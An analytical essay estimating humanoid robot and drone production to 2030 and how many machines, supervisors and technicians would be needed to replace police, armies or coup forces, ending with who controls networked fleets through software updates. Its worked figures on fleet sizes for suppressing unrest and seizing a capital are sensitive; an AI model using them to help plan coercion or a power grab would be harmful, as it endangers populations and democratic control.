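Tesla is now making its Optimus robot at its car plant in Fremont, California, in what Musk calls early production. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full production rate. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) quotes Tesla's announcement that these are its first production-quality robots. In early December Musk put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could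 Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla hasn't said how many robots it makes now. It is also building a second line in Texas with a planned capacity of 10 million robots a year, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides*.

Tesla's Fremont plant is the best available test of how long it takes to turn a car factory into a robot factory. Tesla planned to build its last Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026, and cleared their lines in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). It built the first production robots within about five and a half months of the last cars. If Tesla meets Musk's latest date, reaching full output will take another year. Engineers have about 10,000 parts and production details to get right, the hands are unfinished,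 and China restricts exports of the rare-earth magnets that the motors need.

The main reason for the delay is that Tesla has had to create a supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself. A maker of electric cars can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain", Musk said on an earlier earnings call, according to a transcript from AllMind AI. Chinese makers have an advantage because many of their suppliers already work close together.

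### Growth before and after a demand shock

Most forecasts for 2030 assume that demand grows steadily. In Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which also supplied some of the counts for 2025, Denain and Rivière ask how production would respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They begin with recent growth. The last column converts their doubling times into yearly growth.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Growth per year |
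|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29-fold |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09-fold |

If these trends continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't expect that, because the humanoid trend starts from a few hundred machines and few buyers want the robots for practical work yet. They trust the quadruped trend more.

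Growth in humanoid shipments has slowed only a little since. If makers ship as many humanoids in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times its 2025 total, a rate at which shipments double every seven months.

Denain and Rivière then look at what happened when a war or another emergency suddenly raised demand for a complex product:

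| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
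| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

They conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies yearly growth by about 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production, which now grows 2.3-fold a year, would then grow 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year, doubling about every five to seven months.

They assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027, and that humanoid growth will have slowed by then to a doubling every nine months, with production at about 200,000 a year. Production in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, which is roughly on course for that. Three years of accelerated growth would raise humanoid production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030, and quadruped production from 500,000 a year to between 15 and 60 million.

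Wartime production is an imperfect comparison. Governments at war can make whole industries switch products, which would speed up growth. But robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to buyers than tanks, so companies would raise more money to build them. Wartime growth also ended as soon as government orders did.

### The low figure for FPV drones

The FPV row gives world output growth of only 32% a year, so it cannot describe the small attack drones that Ukraine uses. Ukraine's output of those drones grew roughly ninefold a year between 2022 and 2025.

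The row probably tracks drones of all kinds, since 1.32-fold is very close to the 1.29-fold growth in Epoch AI's figures for all drones. Consumer drones make up most of that total and hide much of the wartime growth. A rough reconstruction supports this. Working back from 16 million drones in 2025 gives about 12.4 million in 2024, of which Ukraine made 2.2 million. If Ukraine increased its output to 4 million and production elsewhere kept growing at the pre-war rate of 1.11-fold, world output would have grown about 1.24-fold. If Russia also increased its output from 1.5 million to 4 million, as figures from Putin and Ukraine's General Staff suggest, world output would have grown 1.42-fold. Epoch AI's 1.29-fold lies between these two estimates.

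A government that urgently wants one kind of machine can therefore increase production at a rate far above the range of 1.4 to 2.2, at least when the machine is simple. Humanoids have far more moving joints than FPV drones and fewer ready-made parts, so fighters and tanks are probably a better guide than drones to how fast humanoid production could grow.

### How long factories take

Making robots in these numbers requires new factories, and Denain and Rivière estimate the delay from recent car plants. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a company with unlimited money could open a humanoid factory in China in six to nine months, but would usually need two years or more elsewhere. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Ford's plant in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch to electric vehicles.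 The Fremont plant produced its first robots slightly faster than that range, but a factory that has made its first robots can still be a year away from full output.

Their estimate of factory space comes from RoboFab, Agility's plant in Oregon. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of the target, which gives 0.09 robots per square foot each year, about the same as the number of cars from a car factory. At that density:

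- 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.
- Around 40,000 people would have to build them.
- Another 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them.

These numbers are modest for a large economy. China could find that many workers in one province. But the output per unit of floor space is uncertain, because RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and the estimate assumes the same space could produce 12 to 40 times as many.

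### Reducers

Motors spin fast but with little force. A reducer is the gear unit between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, and they come in three main types. Dividing the world's yearly output of each type by the number in one robot gives the largest number of humanoids that present supply could support:

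| Type of reducer | World output per year | Per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other joints that bear weight) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Two types of reducer would run out at 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the output of 2025. Denain and Rivière present this as a theoretical maximum because it assumes that nobody else buys reducers, but robotic arms and quadrupeds need them too. Epoch AI's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds implies that each uses four planetary reducers, so the 81,000 made in 2025 used about 324,000, or 11% of the supply. Setting those aside leaves enough for about 446,000 humanoids.

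Better hands would lower the ceiling further. The robot in this calculation has simple hands, while the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. Denain and Rivière say that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. If the 44 extra reducers were all strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of these gears and the ceiling would fall to about 214,000 robots. Finger gears are so small that existing suppliers might struggle to make enough for even that many. A police robot that has to handcuff someone needs capable hands more than a warehouse robot does, though software has sometimes made up for crude grippers.

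At the 2026 growth rate, humanoid output would reach the 500,000 ceiling in 2028, but there will be more reducers by then. Making them requires precision measured in micrometres, but not the clean rooms that make chip factories slow to build, and Chinese firms are already expanding and cutting prices. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. After a demand shock, they think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

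Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position at the joints, are each enough for 1.25 million humanoids. Planetary roller screws would run short at 1.5 million and servo motors at about 4.5 million. These estimates may be too low, because makers publish little about their output. Cameras, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that even a million humanoids would hardly affect the market.

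### Output at the end of 2030

Combining factories and parts gives lower numbers for humanoids than the wartime growth rates do. If the shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building, which leaves about two years of rapid production. Denain and Rivière's estimates of the yearly rate by the end of 2030 are:

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs unusual luck or effort |
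|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production could grow fastest because workshops can assemble drones without waiting for large factories, and their scarcest part, the propeller, is easy to make. Quadrupeds need fewer small gears than humanoids, and their production starts from a larger base. If a government assembled a force of these machines quickly, it would therefore consist mostly of drones, with more quadrupeds than humanoids.

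The table shows production rates at the end of the year, and the number built during the year would be lower. If production grew fivefold over 2030 and ended at 10 million a year, factories would have made about 5 million robots that year. The estimates also depend on robots becoming good enough to cause the shock. Without that shock, output in 2030 could easily be closer to Smart Analytics Global's figure of half a million.

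### A billion robots a year

The boldest estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He argues that once robots can replace people in physical jobs, converted car factories could reach an output of about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. Manufacturing costs in the solar industry fell by 20% with each doubling of output, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would cut the price of a humanoid from about $100,000 to $10,000. Running one would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour. Todd therefore expects enormous demand, but says that clumsy robots or a public backlash could limit it.

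Todd estimates how many robots could be made from the total weight of cars produced. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories made robots instead, at half the efficiency per kilogram, they could produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

Denain and Rivière measured factories by floor space and got a very different answer. They found that a humanoid needs about as much factory floor as a car, so converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year. Tesla's plan for Fremont is closer to Todd's view. Tesla made about 610,000 Model S and Model X cars over 14 years, an average of 44,000 a year, and wants to make a million robots in their place.

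| Method | Robots per car replaced | Robots per year from all car plants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space (Denain and Rivière) | 0.9 | 81 million |
| Weight (Todd) | 9.4 | 840 million |
| Tesla's plan for Fremont | 23 | 2.1 billion |

The Fremont figure is too high to use as a guide, because the car lines could make more in a good year than they did on average, and because it is a target set by Tesla, which has a record of missing its targets. But if the plant makes even 400,000 robots a year by 2028, that would support Todd's method, while an output of 40,000 would support the estimate from floor space.

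Comparing robots with cars by weight also ignores that much of a car is sheet steel, while much of a robot is motors and gears. Building a billion robots a year, each with 22 gear reducers, would require 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times present annual output. Car companies know how to make gears in bulk, but they would have to equip their factories to make reducers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, agreed with Todd's estimate of five years. He recalled that output of combat aircraft in the Second World War grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He took this to mean that humanoid production could grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. But the aircraft growth he described doesn't support that, because production that grew tenfold over two years and then doubled yearly would take about 15 years to reach a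 billion. Todd also thought that five years of tenfold growth was a lot to expect.

The next table shows how long robot production would take to reach a billion a year at each growth rate, starting from 60,000 a year, about the output of 2026.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Kokotajlo's guess | 4 |
| 4.5-fold | American tanks in the Second World War | 6 to 7 |
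| 2.8-fold | American fighters in the Second World War | 9 to 10 |
| 2-fold | Tesla's car production in its best years | 14 |
| 1.7-fold | Smart Analytics Global's forecast to 2030 | 18 |

Todd calculates that it would take 17 years, doubling every year from 10,000 robots, if car factories don't help. A reader who commented on his essay expected 20 years. The commenter argued that a large factory depends on a whole region of suppliers, that electric cars are simple compared with robots, and that technicians still build machines with so many precise joints by hand and would have to calibrate each one. Chinese lines that finish a robot every 15 or 30 minutes have since weakened the last point. The argument about suppliers has held up better. Tesla, for example, has had trouble finding parts for Optimus.

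These timescales all assume that people run the expansion. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make it two to ten times faster, and Kokotajlo thought that if AI ran every stage, production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year. Robots could also help to build more robots, but Denain and Rivière leave this out of their estimates because it would matter only after the first few waves of production. Nobody has evidence for these speeds yet, and the first wave would still depend on the gears and factories that people can supply.

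## How many machines would replace a police force or an army

The world could produce half a million humanoid robots in 2030, or several million if they become good enough to set off a rush of orders. Either number could be more than enough to replace a police force or far too few, depending on the country and on what each machine can do.

### From officers to machines

If a force has P officers who each work h hours a year, it supplies P × h hours of duty. A machine could in principle work all 8,760 hours of the year, but it spends part of them charging, travelling or under repair. The fraction it spends at work is its duty fraction, a. While at work, it does some share of what one officer would do in the same time, which is its work equivalence, e. One machine therefore supplies 8,760 × a × e hours of an officer's work a year, and the number of machines required is:

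N = P × h / (8,760 × a × e)

A country of 50 million people might have 150,000 police officers who each work 1,700 hours a year. Together they work 255 million hours a year, so an average of about 29,000 are on duty at any moment. A machine that works half the time supplies 4,380 hours a year. If it does as much police work per hour as an officer, the country needs about 58,000 machines. If it does a quarter as much, the country needs about 233,000. Both totals are illustrative, because nobody has measured how machines compare with officers across the whole job.

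At a duty fraction of a = 0.5, a machine works 2.6 times as many hours as an officer, so e could fall to 0.39 before the force needed more machines than it had officers. But that duty fraction is optimistic for current humanoids, because charging alone limits most of them to little more than half. At a = 0.25, both fleets would double, to about 116,000 and 466,000.

The fleet also wears out. If each machine lasts L years, the government has to buy N / L machines a year to keep the fleet at full strength. With L = 3, that is about 19,000 a year for the smaller fleet and 78,000 for the larger. Makers worldwide shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026.

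The larger fleet size assumes that each machine can do every police task at a quarter of an officer's pace. Today's robots are more like machines that do some tasks well and cannot do the rest at all. If they could do a quarter of the tasks, about 14,600 robots would take over the work of 37,500 officers, but the government would still need the other 112,500, however many more robots it bought.

### The people who remain

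The number of supervisors follows from the same quantities. On average, N × a machines are on duty at once. If one person can oversee k of them, the force needs N × a / k supervisors at any moment. Each supervisor works only h of the year's 8,760 hours, so it takes 8,760 / h people to fill one post around the clock. Multiplying these and substituting for N gives:

S = P / (e × k)

The duty fraction and the working hours cancel out, so better batteries would reduce the number of machines but not the number of supervisors. For the country with 150,000 police, the formula gives:

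| Machines per supervisor (k) | Supervisors if e = 1 | Supervisors if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| 4 | 37,500 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

If k = 1, machines save no manpower at any fleet size, and if they also work more slowly than officers, the government needs more people than before. The government saves people only when k is greater than 1 / e.

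Repairs require additional staff. If one technician can keep 20 machines running, the fleet of 58,000 needs about 2,900 technicians and the fleet of 233,000 needs about 11,600. With k = 10, the total staff would be about 18,000 for the smaller fleet (12% of the original force) and 72,000 for the larger one (48%). With k = 100, there would be about twice as many technicians as supervisors, so a ruler with highly autonomous robots would depend mainly on the people who repair them.

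### What police drones replace

The best public evidence on e comes from American police departments that send drones to emergency calls, often ahead of a patrol car. Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018. By May 2026 its drones had gone to more than 25,000 calls and arrived first at 17,170 of them, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Some departments also publish how often the drone's video let them close a call without sending anyone.

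| Department | Period | Drone calls or flights | Share closed without an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Six-month pilot from July 2025 | About 3,000 | 10% |
| Chula Vista, California | To 2020 | About 2,500 | 24% |
| Schenectady, New York | 2025 to June 2026 | 1,529 | 33% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 26 weeks in 2025 | Over 1,500 | 41% |

The two highest rates come from companies that sell police drones. Skydio published the one for Lakewood, and the Schenectady figures are in Brinc's *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026). The Los Angeles figure comes from data presented to the city's police commissioners, but the department did not disclose the types of call, according to Police1, a police news site. The types matter because departments choose which calls get a drone. In the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020),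 just over half of the drone calls were about people causing a disturbance or needing a psychological evaluation. A drone can often settle such a call by showing that the person has left or is calm.

These rates also cover only drone calls, which are a small part of police work. Chula Vista's drones went to 4,600 calls in 2023, or 5% of all police calls, according to Government Technology. Western City, a magazine for Californian local officials, reports that the drone operator clears almost a quarter of drone calls without sending officers. That would be about 1,150 calls a year, or just over 1% of all calls. If each would otherwise have taken two officers 45 minutes, the drones saved about 1,700 hours, or one officer's working year.

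Running the drones takes people too. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from an American centre that evaluates police technology, reports that during the week and on special-event weekends, the Miami Beach police keep at least two people on duty for a single launch site, one to fly the drone and one to talk to dispatchers and officers by radio. When one drone is in the air, k is therefore one half, the same as for a Ukrainian FPV team. Staffing such a site for ten hours a day takes 7,300 hours of work a year. If Chula Vista had run just one site, staffed this way, it would have used more than four hours of work for every patrol hour it saved.

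Counting only flight time makes the result look much better. Schenectady's flights lasted 14 minutes on average, or about 357 hours in all, and officers did not have to attend 497 calls. If each call would have taken two officers 45 minutes, as before, each hour of flight saved about two officer-hours of patrol. Most of the labour goes into keeping a crew ready, so a crew that covered several launch sites, or worked in a city with more suitable calls, would save more patrol time per hour on duty.

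CJTTEC reports that police in Brookhaven, Georgia, estimate a drone response costs about 10% as much as sending an officer and a car. But Brookhaven's drones answered only about five calls a day in 2024, and a pilot was stationed on a roof to launch them. The estimate probably leaves out most of the time staff spend waiting.

Automation could raise k fairly soon. Some drones can already take off, fly to an address, return and land on their charging dock without a pilot. Police in Redmond, Washington, fly mostly this way, while police in Miami Beach still fly most missions by hand. Either way, somebody has to watch the video and decide whether the call needs an officer. CJTTEC found little research on how many staff a programme should have, so there is no established figure for k even in this simple job.

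The drones also give some idea of a. Manufacturers advertise flights of 40 to 55 minutes, but some docks charge slowly and do not allow a quick battery swap. If charging took an hour, a drone that flew for 40 minutes could be in the air for at most 40% of the day. Actual use is far lower. If a single drone had flown all 357 of Schenectady's flight hours over a year, it would have been in the air 4% of the time. But patrol officers also spend part of their shifts waiting for calls, so it would be fair to count a drone that is charged and ready as on duty.

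None of these departments is known to have cut officers because of drones. Many turned to drones because they could not hire enough people. In a survey of about 180 American agencies cited by CJTTEC, the number of sworn officers fell by about 5% between January 2020 and January 2023. The hours drones save probably go to other calls, and a department under less pressure might save nothing. By February 2026 more than 1,000 police, fire and emergency agencies had permission from the aviation regulator to automate such flights, according to EFF, a digital-rights group, though some may not have started flying.

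### Arrests, searches and crowds

A drone can close a call without an officer only if nobody needs to be arrested, searched or physically helped. The value of e is near zero for arrests and searches. Officers made the 84 arrests that Schenectady's drones supported. The published drone policies of Brookhaven, Chula Vista and Montgomery County, Maryland, all forbid arming drones or using them for random surveillance. LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* says that the department's drone unit does not patrol and flies only in answer to calls or requests from officers.

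No one has measured e for crowd control. Los Angeles police have flown drones over protests, and a department official told the police commissioners that the drones watch crowds much as lookouts and helicopters have, according to LAist. Drones may reduce the number of lookouts, but officers still have to hold a police line or clear the street.

Robots that can use some physical force on people have existed for a decade. In her 2016 article *Policing Police Robots*, the law professor Elizabeth Joh describes AnBot, a Chinese patrol robot that could move on its own and, on an operator's command, grab people with a mechanical arm or use an electric riot-control tool. Joh also wrote that a swift kick could disable even the most advanced private security robot of the time. Robots have become sturdier since, but there is still no evidence that one can arrest a struggling adult without help.

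Killing requires much less of a machine. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. This was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot to kill. The robot could not make decisions, and officers controlled it remotely throughout. It kept them out of danger but did not reduce the number of officers at the scene.

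The formula divides by e, so the number of machines needed rises steeply as e approaches zero. At e = 0.01, the country with 150,000 police would need 5.8 million machines, and at e = 0 no number would be enough.

A target for robots' share of a police force doesn't show how much of an officer's work the robots can do. In 2017 Dubai said it hoped that robots would make up 25% of its police by 2030 (Ward, *Dubai is introducing robotic policemen, to make up 25% of the force*). The first robot could send video to a command centre, pass on reports of crimes, settle fines, recognise faces and speak nine languages. It was to work mostly in malls and at tourist sites, and the next robots would be receptionists in police stations. An official said the police eventually wanted a robot that could do a normal officer's work.

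Dubai's target of making robots a quarter of its police force would mean one robot for every three officers. If the robots were on duty half the time, they would account for 46% of all duty hours. But if each robot did a twentieth as much work per hour as an officer, the robots would do about 4% of the force's work. Dubai could therefore meet its target and still need almost as many officers.

### When every officer is needed at once

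The main formula assumes that work is spread evenly over the year, but governments need coercion most during mass unrest. In the country with 150,000 police, about 29,000 are on duty at an average moment. During a nationwide uprising, the government could cancel leave and call in off-duty officers, whom it already pays, to put 120,000 on the streets at once, about four times as many.

A fleet of machines has a smaller reserve because it already works longer hours. Suppose the government charges every machine, postpones repairs and gets 90% of the fleet onto the streets. A fleet of 58,000 would then provide about 52,000 machines, less than half of what the government needs even if each is as good as an officer. If c is the share of officers it would call out and r is the share of machines that can turn out together, the fleet it needs is:

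N = c × P / (r × e)

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.9, that is about 133,000 machines at e = 1 and 533,000 at e = 0.25, or 2.3 times the everyday fleet. Even then, most humanoids would have to leave to charge or change batteries after two or three hours, while officers can stay for a shift of ten or twelve. If trouble stays in one city, the government needs fewer machines because it can move them there from elsewhere, as it now does with riot police, but it couldn't do this in a nationwide uprising.

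Supervision would be a bigger problem. One person can oversee ten robots on quiet streets because few need help at the same time. If each robot needs attention 5% of the time, one supervisor could in theory handle 20. If a hostile crowd raises this to 50%, the supervisor can handle only two. Joh similarly says that an operator may have little chance to supervise split-second decisions by dozens of military robots.

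Suppose the country has 15,000 supervisors, enough for normal times at e = 1 and k = 10, and 12,000 come to work during the uprising. If k falls to 2, they can control only 24,000 machines, fewer than the officers on duty on an ordinary day. The rest of the fleet would have to stand idle or act without supervision. To prepare for unrest, a government would therefore need many more trained supervisors than its everyday fleet requires, or machines it trusts to use force by themselves.

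### Four countries

The same formula gives a rough idea of the fleets that real countries would need. Round numbers for police and armed forces are good enough, because a 10% error in the size of a force changes the answer by 10%, while a guess at e could be wrong by a factor of ten. Police are again assumed to work 1,700 hours a year. Soldiers are assumed to be at war and working 12 hours every day, or 4,380 hours a year. A machine at a = 0.5 works the same hours, so one fully capable machine would replace one soldier.

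| Country | Police | Machines if e = 1 | Machines if e = 0.25 | Armed forces | Machines if e = 1 | Machines if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 720,000 | 280,000 | 1.1 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | 5.2 million |
| China | 2 million | 780,000 | 3.1 million | 2 million | 2 million | 8 million |
| Russia | 900,000 | 350,000 | 1.4 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 6 million |
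| Ireland | 14,000 | 5,400 | 22,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 30,000 |

The Russian numbers are approximate authorised strengths, which can differ from the number of people serving. The table leaves out China's large paramilitary police force.

At their late-2026 production rate, the world's humanoid makers would take about four months to build 22,000 robots for Ireland and about 17 years to build 1.1 million for the United States. Production will therefore stop being the main obstacle in small countries first.

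Large countries would have to wait for a demand shock. If output then reached 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030, factories could build enough in about a year or less to replace the police of all four countries at e = 0.25. The number of machines would no longer be the constraint, and the result would depend almost entirely on e and k.

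The share of people still needed does not depend on a country's size. With e = 0.25 and k = 10, all four countries would need supervisors equal to 40% of the original force, or about 290,000 people in the United States and 5,600 in Ireland. The smaller group would be easier to select for loyalty.

Replacing soldiers with machines is much harder in wartime because the enemy destroys the machines. If robots at the front lasted three months on average, Russia would need 6 million a year to maintain a fleet of 1.5 million, even if each could do everything a soldier does. If each could do only a quarter of a soldier's work (e = 0.25), Russia would need 24 million a year. In peacetime, with a service life of three years, half a million a year would maintain the fleet of 1.5 million.

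### Twenty per thousand

Occupying a hostile country, or putting down a long revolt at home, takes more people than ordinary policing. The usual yardstick comes from James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the size of the force should depend on the population and not on the number of guerrillas, because most of its members have to protect and control ordinary people. He compared soldiers and police combined with the number of inhabitants:

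| Case | Security forces | Population | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police in the United States, 1990s | – | – | 2.3 |
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | – | – | 2.2 |
| United Nations mission in Cambodia | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
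| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

Brutality does not necessarily reduce the number of troops a campaign needs. Quinlivan notes that critics blamed the Indian campaign for hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, yet it still needed large forces because some of the population supported the insurgents.

The highest ratio, 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, later became a rule of thumb. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Quinlivan used it to estimate that stabilising 25 million Iraqis would take 500,000 foreign troops, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). IDA, an American defence research institute, notes that a 2006 American field manual on counterinsurgency also gave figures for troops per 1,000 inhabitants.

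At 20 per 1,000 residents, the country of 50 million would need a million people, nearly seven times its police force. If they worked 12-hour days, a million machines could replace them at e = 1, or 4 million at e = 0.25. The United States would need 6.8 million people, China 28 million, Russia 2.9 million and Ireland 108,000. These are upper benchmarks for a population in revolt, and most regimes survive with far smaller forces.

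Critics mainly object that the rule rests on a few selected cases and ignores how many people are fighting. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said that enough troops were necessary but not sufficient for success. By his figures, the United Nations mission in Cambodia had as many people per inhabitant as the constabulary in Germany. The constabulary did its job well, but he judged that the mission had no plausible ability to coerce or protect the population. The ratio for Malaya also leaves out a part-time Home Guard of 210,000, which would raise it from 20 to 58.

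A larger study supports a different rule. The Dupuy Institute, an American military research group, analysed 83 conflicts and found that outcomes closely followed the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops for each insurgent nearly always won, and some won with fewer. If the country of 50 million faced 20,000 insurgents, this rule would require 200,000 troops, a fifth of Quinlivan's number. At e = 0.25, replacing them would take 800,000 machines instead of 4 million.

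The number of troops needed also depends on strategy. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that protecting and controlling the population takes more troops per inhabitant than hunting the enemy. Hunting is what machines currently do best. Drones that find and kill fighters could reduce the troops needed for it, but people would still have to do the larger task of guarding and controlling towns.

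These ratios leave out the time soldiers need at home, which gives machines an advantage. Quinlivan calculated that if a fifth of an army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years between tours. For every soldier deployed, four others are resting, retraining or preparing to go. Machines need repairs but no leave, so 10,000 fully capable machines abroad could do work that would otherwise require an army of 50,000. However, the four-fifths at home are available in an emergency, so a government that cut them would lose that reserve.

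### Seizing a capital

Taking power can require far fewer people than keeping order. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Three battalions of about 600 soldiers each would have about 1,800 in total. On 12-hour shifts, 1,800 machines could replace them at e = 1, and 7,200 at e = 0.25. AgiBot alone shipped more than 7,200 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Its robots could not seize a ministry, but once robots could do a soldier's work, a shortage of machines would not hold back a plotter for long.

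A few battalions are enough to seize power only when everyone else stands aside. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed or fail through coordination among the security forces. Officers cannot easily tell which side is winning, and choosing the wrong one is very dangerous, so they try to join the side they expect others to join.

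The failed Soviet coup of 1991 is one of Singh's examples. The plotters had much more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. According to War on the Rocks, the plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey.

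Obedient machines would have removed that doubt. A plotter with 2,000 of them would know that they would attack when ordered. Other officers would know it too, and might therefore give in. But the machines could also unite soldiers against a plotter who had no human support. Nobody has tested either possibility, so the historical figure of a few battalions is a weak guide to how many machines a plotter would need.

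Controlling the city afterwards takes a larger force. Quinlivan noted that many capitals have grown from small, stable towns into large centres of disorder. He also argued that an intervening force loses credibility if it doesn't quickly bring the capital under visible control. At his highest ratio, a capital with 5 million residents would need a force of 100,000 people, or 400,000 machines at e = 0.25. At the lower ratio of the 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic, it would still need 33,000 people, or about 130,000 machines.

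Most coup leaders avoid this problem by taking over the existing police and army. Political scientists at Auburn University write that a coup succeeds only if the rank and file are willing to take orders from the new leaders. If they refused, a plotter would need enough machines to replace them. In the country of 50 million, everyday policing alone would take at least 58,000 machines, about 30 times as many as seizing the capital.

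## Who controls the machines once they are built

A coup leader who cannot win over the police would need tens of thousands of machines and would need them to obey him. Whether they obey him depends on who can give them orders or change their software. That can be very different for a stock of drones than for a fleet of networked robots, even if both contain a million machines.

### A million drones and a million robots

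In 2025 Ukraine's army received about a million FPV drones every four months. More than 160 companies make them, and many of the drones run on open-source flight software that no company controls once the drone has left the workshop. The drones go to brigades and specialist units, where each needs a pilot and usually a navigator. Anyone who wanted to turn a million of them against the government would have to win over a large part of the roughly 50,000 people in the drone units. A million drones would last about five months at the rate the army used them that year.

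Suppose one company has sold a million robots and can update all of them over the internet. If 50 employees write, check and release the updates, a plotter might need the cooperation of only those 50. Tesla can already update its cars this way. AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records Elon Musk telling investors that a software update would make millions of cars already on the road fully self-driving. He presented this as a commercial advantage, and customers' cars still needed a supervising driver at the time. But a company could use the same channel to make a change that owners did not want.

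Remote access does not always give full command. Stopping a machine is the easiest thing to do remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, and found when the machines reached Chechnya that someone had locked them remotely. Getting robots to do something new is harder, because someone first has to write software that works. If the robots run on onboard computers, the owner can also disconnect them and keep using the installed software, though the robots will miss later corrections.

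### Robot workers as a reserve army

RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that a country with enough robots to run its economy also has a military force larger than any human army in history. RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological change, reasons that "the workforce is the reserve" because new software could turn a warehouse robot into a guard in an afternoon, without recruitment or training. It also notes that car plants switched to building tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.

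The wartime example supports a weaker claim. It shows that factories can switch to making weapons, but nobody turned the cars already on the road into tanks. Converting working robots would take several things that a warehouse does not provide:

| What conversion needs | What a warehouse robot has | Who could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Software for guarding, restraining or fighting | Software for moving goods | The maker's engineers |
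| Weapons or restraints | Grippers or simple hands | Armourers and technicians |
| A command link that works outdoors | The building's own network | Mobile network operators, or anyone with a jammer |
| Charging and repair in the field | Charging points and technicians on site | Repair staff |
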